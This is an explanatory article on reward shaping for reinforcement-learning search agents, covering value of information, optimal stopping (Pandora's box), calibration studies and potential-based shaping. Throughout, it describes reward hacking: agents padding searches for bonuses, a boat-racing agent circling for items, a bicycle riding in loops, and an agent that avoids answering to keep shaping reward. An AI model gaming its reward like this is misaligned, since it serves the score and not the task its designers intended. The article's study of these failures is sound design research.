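# Reward shaping for information-gathering agents, and the proxy behaviour it produces

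## What is reward shaping for an information-gathering agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward shaping adds extra rewards or penalties to the reward for the task itself, to guide learning or speed it up.

Reward shaping gets difficult when the agent's job involves finding things out. A diagnostic system that orders tests, or a language model that searches the web before it answers, spends much of its effort on actions that accomplish nothing in themselves. The designer has to decide whether to reward or penalize those actions, and by how much. The agent may keep searching long after it knows the answer if the reward is too high, and it guesses if the penalty is too high.

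### An agent with ten searches

A search agent is a language model that learns to call search or browsing tools over several turns before it answers. Suppose one gets a question and can search up to ten times before answering. This limit is realistic, since *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) allowed its research agents ten tool-call turns in evaluation and twenty in training.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop that has since become a common baseline. The model writes some reasoning, then a query between two markers. Ordinary software detects the closing marker, runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its action limit.

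The model is called the *agent*, and each search or answer is an *action*. The *state* is the full situation, including facts that the agent can't see, such as which answer is right. An *observation* is what the agent sees, here a page of search results. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer.

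The agent's aim is to maximise its expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards may count for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write the return from step $t$ in the standard way:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, that reward is worth the same after two searches as after ten. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its value at the outset is about 0.90 if the agent answers after two searches and about 0.60 if it answers after ten, so discounting penalizes delay. Nearly all language model training sets $\gamma = 1$, according to Yang and colleagues. Designers who want shorter rollouts usually add an explicit penalty instead.

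### Acting on a belief

The ten-search agent cannot directly observe the fact it is looking for. It sees documents, some of them wrong or irrelevant, and must act on what it believes after reading them. This is called partial observability, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the classic treatment. The agent in that paper keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it after every observation.

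In a well-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so listening, which has a reward of −1, is far better. After one growl from the left, the agent believes there is an 85% chance that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening again. After two growls from the same side, the belief reaches about 97%, and opening the other door is worth roughly +6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger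 two more times on one side than on the other.

Listening always gives a reward of −1 and doesn't move the tiger. It is useful only because it helps the agent choose a better door afterwards. The *value of information* is the expected gain in task reward from deciding after an observation instead of before it. A planner that ignores this value performs badly. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes a planner that treats the state as known and never listens, because listening neither gives a positive reward nor leads to a state where the planner can get one.

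A well-informed agent needs no bonus for listening. Kaelbling and colleagues note that their framework doesn't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The reward for opening the right door and the true penalty for listening already determine how much listening is optimal. So a bonus for evidence is there to help an agent learn, and isn't part of what people wanted the agent to achieve.

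### The general shaped reward

Most of the rewards that designers give to information-gathering agents fit one pattern, though few use every term:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{evidence}} - C_{\text{time}} - C_{\text{actions}}$$

The *task reward* is given for doing what the designer wants done. For the search agent of Jin and colleagues, it is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no other terms. A reward that depends only on the final result, like this one, is an *outcome reward*.

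The *evidence reward* goes to an agent that finds information a scoring rule counts as relevant. In *SIGHT* (2026), a search agent extracts passages as evidence and receives a reward of 0.2 if they contain the correct answer, even when its own answer is wrong. Designers can also reward an agent for reducing uncertainty. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that asks questions before it guesses. The model's reward is a weighted sum of how much information the current question should yield and whether the model guesses correctly within three turns.

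A *time penalty* subtracts reward for each step or unit of length, or discounts later rewards, which pushes the agent to finish. An *action penalty* subtracts reward for each action of a given kind, such as a search or a laboratory test, so the agent learns to use that action sparingly. *RetroAgent* (2026) uses an action penalty. Its agent plans how to synthesise a molecule by working backwards to available building blocks. The agent earns a positive reward only for a complete route, and it loses reward for excessive calls to the chemistry model that proposes each step and for routes with too many steps. Many systems also add small penalties for malformed output, which concern formatting more than evidence.

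Designers disagree on whether to reward or penalize searching. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes an agent for each search on a question that needed none. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives an agent a bonus for search effort, because its search engine depends heavily on keywords and the first few phrasings of a query may fail. Both rewards are gated by accuracy, with the penalty applying only to fully correct answers and the bonus only to answers that earn some credit for accuracy.

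### Why one reward at the end gives little guidance

The task reward alone makes the right behaviour optimal, so the usual justification for the extra terms is that optimal behaviour can be very hard to find. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a search agent has to decide: when to search, how to phrase the query, and how to use the results in its reasoning. Without the extra terms, the agent has to learn all of this from a single reward at the end.

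This problem gets worse as the reward moves further from the observation. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes it for planners that judge actions by simulating possible futures. These planners value information correctly given unlimited time, but when time is limited they may never simulate the particular sequence of actions that turns an observation into a reward, so the observation looks worthless. The tiger problem is easy in this respect because the reward can be only two steps away from the first listen.

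For language models, the details depend on the training method. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. It works like this:

1. Take one question and let the current model attempt it several times. The original work used 64 attempts per question.
2. Compute the reward of each attempt.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each.
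4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives each attempt its *advantage*.
5. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

In the basic version, every word that the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful rollout therefore gets as much encouragement as the search that found the answer. (Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved text itself from the adjustment, since the model didn't write it.)

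Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and finding the relevant document adds 0.2, the first time only. Each turn subtracts 0.01, and each search subtracts a further 0.04. The four hypothetical rollouts below, all for the same question, show what shaping changes.

| Rollout | Shaped reward | Advantage, task reward only | Advantage, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 searches, document found, correct | 1.04 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
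| 8 searches, document found, correct | 0.79 | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| 2 searches, document found, wrong | 0.09 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| No search, wrong | −0.01 | −1.00 | −1.09 |

The task reward alone gives the quick success the same score as the slow one, and the near miss the same score as the blind guess. The shaped reward gives the two cases in each pair different scores.

An evidence reward makes a bigger difference when every rollout in the group gets the same task reward, because it gives the model something to learn from. With the task reward alone, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. This happens a lot with hard questions. If five steps must each go right and each does so half the time, one rollout in 32 succeeds, and a group of eight will contain no success about 78% of the time.

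Dividing by the group's standard deviation may also give the shaping terms too much weight. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong, but one found the document while three guessed blindly. The rewards are 0.09 and three times −0.01. The gap is only 0.1, but the standard deviation is also small, so the rollout that found the document gets an advantage of about +1.73, more than the best correct answer got in the table. The designer meant the evidence reward to be a fifth of the task reward, but in this group it is the entire signal. The same is true of costs when every rollout is correct.

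The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It reports a proposal to drop the division, but hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most instructive, would then count for less.

An outcome reward alone can also reward an agent for a correct answer that didn't come from searching well. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions had supporting documents missing from the collection that the agent could search. An agent with only an outcome reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 831 of them, every rollout was correct, which taught the agent nothing. On the other 866, training may largely have reinforced good guesses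 from memory as if they were good searches.

Extra reward terms don't necessarily help, despite the reasonable case for them. In the same study, Zhao and colleagues compared the plain outcome reward with three methods that give finer credit to individual steps, across five combinations of model and tool format. The plain reward had the best average accuracy in three of the five. One alternative, which rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of producing the correct answer, nearly matched the plain reward on one model (49.1% against 49.5%) but did much worse on another (29.7% against 45.5%). I wouldn't apply the result to long investigations, because the agents could make at most four tool calls by default and mostly averaged about two. A single reward at the end should do the least harm in such short rollouts.

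### Mispriced and counterfeit

Shaping can produce *proxy behaviour*, which raises the shaped reward without helping with the task, or even while making performance on it worse. Researchers often call this reward hacking, a term that also has formal definitions. It can have two different causes.

Suppose a newspaper pays a fact-checker a fee for every source who confirms a claim. Six people have confirmed a date, and the checker calls a seventh, who confirms it too. The newspaper is getting the genuine confirmations it pays for, but more than it needs, because it set the fee too high. This is a *mispriced trade-off*. Mispricing can also lead to too few confirmations, since a checker who had to pay for the calls might stop after one.

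Now suppose the checker calls a friend who will confirm anything. The checker logs another confirmation and collects the fee, but nobody has learned anything more about the date. This is a *counterfeit*, in which the agent earns the reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure.

A better-chosen penalty fixes the first problem. In *RetroAgent*, a heavier penalty on long routes encourages shorter ones, and a heavier penalty on model calls encourages exploration that uses fewer of them, so the designer can adjust the penalties until the balance looks right. *SAAS* argues that questions differ in how much searching they need, so any uniform penalty per search is wrong for some of them. This is still a problem of choosing the right penalties, but the designer has more of them to set.

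If a newspaper pays reporters for each phone call, lowering the fee makes calls made only to collect it less tempting, but it discourages honest calls too. To discourage only the former, the newspaper has to change what it counts. Yang and colleagues recount a classic case from a boat-racing game in which the agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The items were supposed to indicate progress along the course, but the agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

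Real cases can fall in between. An agent that gets a bonus for every search may run extra queries that each turn up a little more, which is over-rewarded diligence, or it may send the same query ten times, which is closer to forgery. The reward total looks the same either way, so someone has to read the queries to tell which happened.

Yang and colleagues conclude that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new that it could exploit. Some shaping rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, notably those based on changes in a *potential*, a number assigned to each state. But designers usually add other rewards and penalties as well. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses a reward of that form for newly acquired facts, but also penalises repeated searches and sets the final reward to zero if the agent answers with no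 facts in its store. The last rule sensibly discourages answers without evidence, but it also gives the agent an incentive to store something, whether or not the answer depends on it.

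## How much evidence should an agent gather before it stops?

An agent should keep gathering evidence as long as the next piece is worth more than it costs. This means the true cost to whoever runs the agent, which may differ from the penalty in the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a study of how language models weigh exploration against its cost, mentions API fees, waiting time and the burden on the user. A designer has to express these in the same units as the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search has a true cost of 0.04, searching once on each of 25 questions has a total cost of 1, which one more correct answer would exactly offset.

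This rule is the standard for judging an agent's searching. *Over-search* is searching for something the agent already knows or has found, which costs money and can't improve the answer. *Under-search* is answering without a search that would have been worth its cost. Both are mistakes given the task and the true cost of searching, regardless of the shaped reward.

### The value of information

For a final decision $a$ and an observation $o$, the value of information is:

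$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}} \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}} \mid a]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the best decision after each possible observation, averaged according to how likely each observation is. The second term is the expected reward of the best decision the agent can make now.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a company has its head office in Lyon and 30% sure that it is in Marseille. One web page would settle the question, so reading it raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.7 to 1, and its value is 0.3. A different page would only move the agent's confidence in Lyon from 70% to either 90% or 60%. The agent would answer "Lyon" in either case, so if it has to answer straight afterwards, that page is worth nothing. A bonus for reducing uncertainty would still tend to reward the agent for reading it.

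The tiger problem shows why the words "straight afterwards" matter. The first listen raises the value of the best door from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5 for a penalty of 1. The second listen looks useless by the same calculation. About 75% of the time it agrees with the first, which makes the best door worth about +6.7. Otherwise the value returns to −45, so the average is still −6.5.

Listening again is still right, because the agent can keep listening after two conflicting growls. If the game ends at the first door and later rewards count in full, an agent that waits until one side is two growls ahead earns about 4.0 on average, after subtracting the penalties for about 2.7 listens. Waiting for a lead of three earns about 5.2, and a lead of four about 4.2. So the value of an observation includes the value of the further observations it makes worthwhile.

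In the original problem, the best rule is to wait for a lead of two, because a new game starts after the agent opens a door and later rewards are discounted, so every listen also delays the next prize. If listening is right 65% of the time instead of 85%, each listen is less informative, and the agent should listen more, until it has a lead of five.

The agent does all this listening without an evidence reward, and adding one could easily ruin the policy. A bonus of 2 per listen would turn the penalty of 1 into a net reward of 1, and without discounting the agent would never have a reason to open a door.

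### What happens when the price is wrong

Return to the search agent with a limit of ten searches, and suppose that its accuracy depends on the number of searches as follows.

| Searches | Accuracy | Gain from the last search | Accuracy minus true cost (0.04 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
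| 5 | 0.845 | 0.005 | 0.645 |

An agent should stop searching when the next search would improve its accuracy by less than the penalty for making it, even if it could still become more accurate. With a penalty of 0.04 per search, three searches are best here, because the third raises accuracy by 0.05 and the fourth by only 0.02. A fourth and fifth search would together add 0.025 to accuracy but incur a penalty of 0.08, and searches after the fifth would add nothing.

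Suppose the designer adds a bonus for searching or sets the charge too high. The agent then compares each gain with the net charge in its reward, but the last column below still uses the true cost.

| Net charge per search in the reward | Searches the agent makes | Accuracy | Accuracy minus true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (true cost, less a bonus of 0.05) | 10, the limit | 0.845 | 0.445 |
| 0.01 (true cost, less a bonus of 0.03) | 4 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
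| 0.04 (true cost) | 3 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Small errors in the charge do little harm. The agent makes three searches at any charge between 0.02 and 0.05, and even a charge of 0.10, two and a half times the true cost, loses only 0.01.

The damage from a bonus grows suddenly once the bonus exceeds the 0.04 deducted for each search. A bonus of 0.03 leads to one unnecessary search. A bonus of exactly 0.04 cancels the deduction, so the agent has no reason to prefer five searches to ten. At 0.05, each search adds 0.01 to the agent's reward even when it finds nothing, and the agent stops only because it reaches the limit. If the limit were twenty, the result would be worth 0.045, much less than the 0.40 from guessing without a search.

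A designer who doesn't know the true cost can try several charges and compare the results. Earlier reinforcement learning work on classification with costly features does this. A program buys measurements, such as medical tests, one at a time and then assigns a label. Its reward subtracts the cost of the measurements multiplied by a weight. Training at several weights produces a curve of accuracy against cost, and the designer can pick a point on it. In the example above, the points run from 0.40 accuracy with no searches to 0.84 with four. The curve shows how much each improvement in accuracy costs, but people still have to decide whether the improvement is worth it.

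These tables describe what a perfect optimiser would do. A later section explains why trained agents may stop earlier or later than that.

### Pandora's box

The tables also assume that the number of searches is fixed in advance. A real agent sees each result before deciding whether to search again, so it can stop early if one is good enough. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem that economists now call Pandora's box.

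Pandora faces several closed boxes. Box $i$ contains a prize $x_i$, and she knows the probability of each possible prize but not which one is inside. Opening the box costs $c_i$. She can open boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, keeping only the best prize she has found. The prizes are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one.

Weitzman showed that she needs only one number for each box, its *reservation price* $z_i$. If later rewards count in full, it solves:

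$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - z_i,\ 0)\big] = c_i$$

Suppose Pandora already holds a prize worth $z_i$. Opening the box helps her only if it contains a better prize, and her gain is then the difference in value. The reservation price is the value of $z_i$ at which her expected gain equals the cost of opening the box. If she holds a prize worth more than that, she shouldn't open it.

The best policy then has two rules:

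1. If you open a box, open the one with the highest reservation price.
2. Stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

If a box costs 0.04 to open and contains a prize of 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, its reservation price z solves 0.2 × (1 − z) = 0.04, so z = 0.8. Pandora should open it if her best prize so far is worth less than 0.8. When every success is worth the same amount $R$, and box $i$ costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, its reservation price is $R - c_i/p_i$. She should therefore start with the box that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. For example, a source with a 10% chance of holding the answer at a cost of 0.01 comes before one with a 40% chance at a cost of 0.06.

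The best option to investigate first can be the one worth less on its own. In Weitzman's main example, a company can develop two technologies but would only use one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, which has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. It can stop if omega succeeds and develop alpha if omega fails. The reservation prices, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, give the same order.

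A box's reservation price depends on the chance of a prize good enough to end the search. The low end of the box's range of prizes has no effect, because a bad prize leaves Pandora with what she already had. For a search agent, this favours trying a source that will probably fail but might settle the question, ahead of one that reliably gives modest help.

If later rewards count for less, the reservation price solves a slightly longer equation, where $\beta_i$ is the discount for the time that opening the box takes:

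$$c_i = \beta_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - z_i,\ 0)\big] - (1-\beta_i)\, z_i$$

Weitzman's proof guarantees a reservation price only if opening the box has a positive cost or delays a discounted reward. If a bonus exceeds the cost and there is no discounting ($\beta_i = 1$), opening another box is always better than stopping, however good the prize already found, as happened with the bonus of 0.05. Most language model training doesn't discount later rewards, so with such a bonus, nothing in the reward would stop the agent before its limit.

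*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the rule to language models that write several answers to a prompt and keep the best. Each new answer is a box, opening it takes computation, and the prize is the score from a separate reward model. The quality of the answers isn't known in advance, so the system updates an optimistic estimate of the reservation price as it goes and stops once its best score exceeds the estimate. On two datasets, this matched the reward of a fixed number of attempts with 15–35% fewer attempts on average. The method needs a score for every answer, but a search agent usually has none and has to judge for itself whether what it has found is good enough.

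### Where search agents differ from Pandora

The independence assumption fits web search badly. One page may contain the name the agent needs for its next query, or show that a whole line of inquiry is pointless. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box should be opened earlier if its contents give information about other boxes, but he found no simple rule for that case. A limit on how many boxes can be opened also changes the best choice. If the company in his example could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

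In the original problem, Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies the case where she can take a closed box, much as a search agent can answer from memory without searching. Taking a closed box saves the cost of inspection but risks a disappointing prize, and the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop may both differ from the original rules.

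Pandora also keeps only one prize, while a research question may need several facts together. Suppose accuracy is 0.40 with no documents, 0.42 with one and 0.80 with two, because the answer combines facts from both. If each search carries a penalty of 0.04, an agent that looks only one search ahead will never start, because the first search gains only 0.02. Two searches would gain 0.40 for a total penalty of 0.08.

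Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, ran into this problem when choosing tools for an agent. Their system receives a ranked list of tools, such as databases and search engines, and decides how far down the list to go before the agent starts work. The payoff is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task requires, minus a price $\lambda$ for each unit of tool cost. Comparing only "stop now" with "add one more tool and stop", the system should continue if:

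$$\frac{V_{t+1} - V_t}{c} \geq \lambda$$

Here $V_t$ is the expected task value with the first $t$ tools, and $c$ is the cost of the next one.

An agent therefore needs to know more than whether it has enough evidence when deciding whether to stop. Suppose it is 60% sure that it has everything it needs, and adding the next tool carries a penalty equivalent to 0.10. If that tool has a 30% chance of completing the set, the agent should add it. If the chance is 5%, it should stop. Its confidence in what it already has is the same in both cases, and could be perfectly accurate. A rule such as "stop when you are 80% sure" ignores the next tool's chance of completing the set.

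Feng and colleagues trained their stopping rule on the difference in value between stopping now and stopping at the best later point, so it could learn to continue past a tool that is useless alone. On a benchmark of retail customer service tasks, it earned more reward than a rule that stopped at a fixed level of predicted sufficiency in all ten combinations of ranking method and cost scheme, and the gap was statistically clear in nine. In live runs, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with comparable task success. A simpler rule, which divided each tool's relevance score by its cost and used a tuned cutoff, remained competitive when tool costs were moderate.

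### Calibrate-Then-Act

Even the best stopping rule needs good estimates of what the agent knows and what it could find out. Ding and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such rules, and whether explicit estimates help. Their method puts an estimate of the hidden facts, which they call a *prior*, in the model's prompt. All three tasks penalize exploration by multiplying the final reward by a discount factor. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that can reason at length before it acts.

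**The box task.** One of several boxes contains a prize of 1, and the agent may check a box or commit to one. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by $\gamma$. If $q$ is the probability of the most likely box, committing is worth $q$, and checking that box first is worth:

$$\gamma\big(q + (1-q)\,V_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

$V_{\text{rest}}$ is the value of playing on with the remaining boxes. The agent should choose whichever is larger.

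In one of the paper's examples, three boxes have probabilities of 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, and $\gamma$ is 0.2. Committing is worth 0.68 and checking only 0.192, so the agent should commit. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, checking the first box would be worth about 0.87, so the agent should check. The paper also gives a shortcut, which is to commit if the highest probability exceeds $\gamma$ and check otherwise. This is exact for two boxes but can lead to too much checking with three. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 and $\gamma$ at 0.6, an agent following the shortcut would check, which is worth 0.49, although committing is worth 0.55.

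To follow the optimal policy reliably, the model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason before acting. With both, it followed the policy in 94 of 100 games. When it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it did so in only 20. Without the probabilities it did so in 23, but that comparison is less informative because the policy depends on numbers the model hadn't seen.

**The question task.** The agent answers factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and may look something up once. Looking it up multiplies the reward by $\gamma$, which varied between 0.1 and 0.65. If $p_{\text{direct}}$ is the chance of a correct answer from memory and $p_{\text{ret}}$ the chance after retrieval, the agent should retrieve when:

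$$\gamma \, p_{\text{ret}} \geq p_{\text{direct}}$$

An agent that always retrieved was right 57.8% of the time. If we use that as $p_{\text{ret}}$, retrieval is worthwhile when the agent's chance of being right from memory is below about 29% at $\gamma = 0.5$, or about 12% at $\gamma = 0.2$.

The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to $p_{\text{direct}}$. Ding and colleagues measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, at 0.618. An agent that never retrieved was right only 22.6% of the time, so most of this gap must come from overconfidence. Fitting a curve on separate questions to convert stated confidence into observed accuracy cut the error to 0.029.

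| Agent | Retrieved | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| No reasoning, no prior | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Reasoning, no prior | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Reasoning, with prior | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The most accurate agent received much less reward than the highest-scoring one, because it retrieved almost every time and the penalty for retrieval was large. Without a prior, the reasoning model tended to answer if a plausible candidate came to mind and retrieve if none did, with little regard for the penalty. With the prior, it retrieved more often when the penalty was small and less often when it was large, but its reward rose by only 0.01. All five agents worked from a prompt or a fixed rule, so we can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning would have fixed the problem.

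Ding and colleagues used a file task to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training plus a prior. The agent has to answer a question about a data file without knowing three formatting details: which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, and whether to skip the first row. It can run a small test that reveals one detail, or run its code with a guess and see whether it works. Each action discounts the reward, and the discount for a code run varied from half to four times the discount for a test.

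The filename hints at the format. A small separate model learned to turn these hints into probabilities. Its accuracy was 67%, about the highest possible because the task was deliberately random. Ordinary reinforcement learning had access to the same filenames and formats, so it could in principle have learned to use the hints without the separate model.

The ordinary agent always ran tests before its first code attempt, even when running code carried the smaller penalty. The agent with the prior changed its approach as the penalties changed. Average reward was 0.259 for the ordinary agent and 0.268 with the prior, and both answered over 99% of the questions correctly. The prior helped significantly at the two settings where the penalty for running code was relatively low, and made no significant difference at the other two. That fits the behaviour, since always testing first is reasonable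 when a failed code run carries a large penalty.

A bad prior gave worse results than no prior. When Ding and colleagues replaced the learned probabilities with equal ones, the reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. With confidently wrong probabilities, it fell to 0.203, below the 0.229 that the model scored with no training and no prior.

### The right price with the wrong belief

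Both agents in the file task trained with the correct search penalties, but one ignored a difference that should have changed its behaviour. Even if the reward penalises a search by the right amount, the agent still has to estimate how much the search would help, which depends on what it already knows. An agent that wrongly believes it is 90% likely to be right will estimate a gain of at most 0.10 from searching, however large the real gain is.

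Changing the search penalty can't fully correct this. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on half its questions, with or without a search. On the other half, it is right 20% of the time from memory and 75% of the time after one search. It is equally confident about both halves. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each search uses resources worth 0.04, searching on every question yields 0.81 on average, and never searching yields 0.575. An agent that could tell the halves apart would search only on the second and average 0.83. A uniform penalty can't make the first agent search this selectively, because it affects both halves in the same way. This is one reason some designers make the penalty depend on whether the question needed a search.

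Good average calibration isn't enough either. The agent is right 57.5% of the time from memory, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 57.5% confidence on every question, but that wouldn't help it choose which questions to search on. The correction that Ding and colleagues applied to stated confidence can't distinguish between two questions with the same stated confidence, which may be why removing almost all of the calibration error in the question task raised the reward so little.

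## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A large enough bonus per search makes it optimal to search until the limit. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met the same problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward for heading towards the goal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recount that the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

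A bicycle riding in a loop moves as far away from the goal as it moves towards it, so the loop can yield a net reward only if the penalty for moving away is smaller than the reward for moving closer. Suppose the agent receives 0.01 for each metre closer and no penalty for each metre away. A loop that goes 50 metres closer and 50 metres back yields 0.50, and the agent can repeat it forever. If the penalty were 0.01 for each metre away, the loop would yield a total of zero.

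With that penalty, the reward depends only on the change in distance, so the agent loses the reward for any progress it undoes. The same idea works for evidence.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell turned the idea into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward:

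$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal with this extra reward are exactly those that were optimal without it. The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Over three steps, with later rewards discounted in the usual way, they come to:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

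The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For a rollout of $T$ steps, the sum is:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so it can't change $\Phi(s_0)$. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the other term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then lowers every policy's return by the same $\Phi(s_0)$. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the whole ranking of policies stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

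The best policy stays the same even if the potential is badly chosen. A designer could give a high potential to states in which the agent holds useless documents. The agent might waste a lot of training on collecting them, but hoarding them would never become optimal. The same is true if the potential puts the wrong value on useful evidence.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward must have this form to leave the best policy unchanged in every possible environment, though many other rewards are harmless in particular environments. In the earlier ten-search example, a bonus of 0.01 per search lowers the net charge from 0.04 to 0.03, and the agent still makes three searches. But on a question where the fourth search raised accuracy by 0.035, the same bonus would add an unnecessary search.

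Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some moves between states are impossible. This requires a condition they call *distinguishing actions*. Whenever a state could lead to two different next states, there must be two different actions that could lead to them, so that the agent could choose between them in some possible environment. Their proof also assumes a never-ending task with discounting.

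### The last step has to take the payment back

A search agent's rollout ends when the agent answers, and the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then depends on what the agent did. The standard fix is to require the potential to be zero at the end of the rollout, whatever state the agent ends in. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits this fix to Grzes (2017).

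Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each relevant document the agent holds, and $\gamma$ is 1. Finding three documents adds 0.3 to the agent's reward. When the agent answers, the potential drops to zero, so the last step subtracts 0.3. The table omits search penalties.

| Rollout | Task reward | Paid for documents | Total if the last step takes it back | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 documents, correct | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
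| No documents, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 documents, wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No documents, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last step, an agent that answers wrongly keeps 0.3, and the best policy changes. An agent that already knows the answer could reply at once for a reward of 1. But if each search finds one document and carries a penalty of 0.04, three unnecessary searches earn 0.3 in shaping reward and lose 0.12 in penalties, so the best policy is to search first.

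With $\gamma = 1$, the final potential can have any value that is the same for every ending. With discounting, it should be zero, because a positive final value would add more to the return of a short rollout than to that of a long one.

Müller and Kudenko note that the potential must also be zero when training software cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, a case designers can easily forget. Suppose the software resets the potential when the agent answers but not when it reaches its limit of ten searches. An agent with three documents can answer, for an expected reward equal to its chance of being right, or keep searching until the limit and keep 0.3 in shaping reward. If its chance of being right is below 30%, it gets more reward by never answering.

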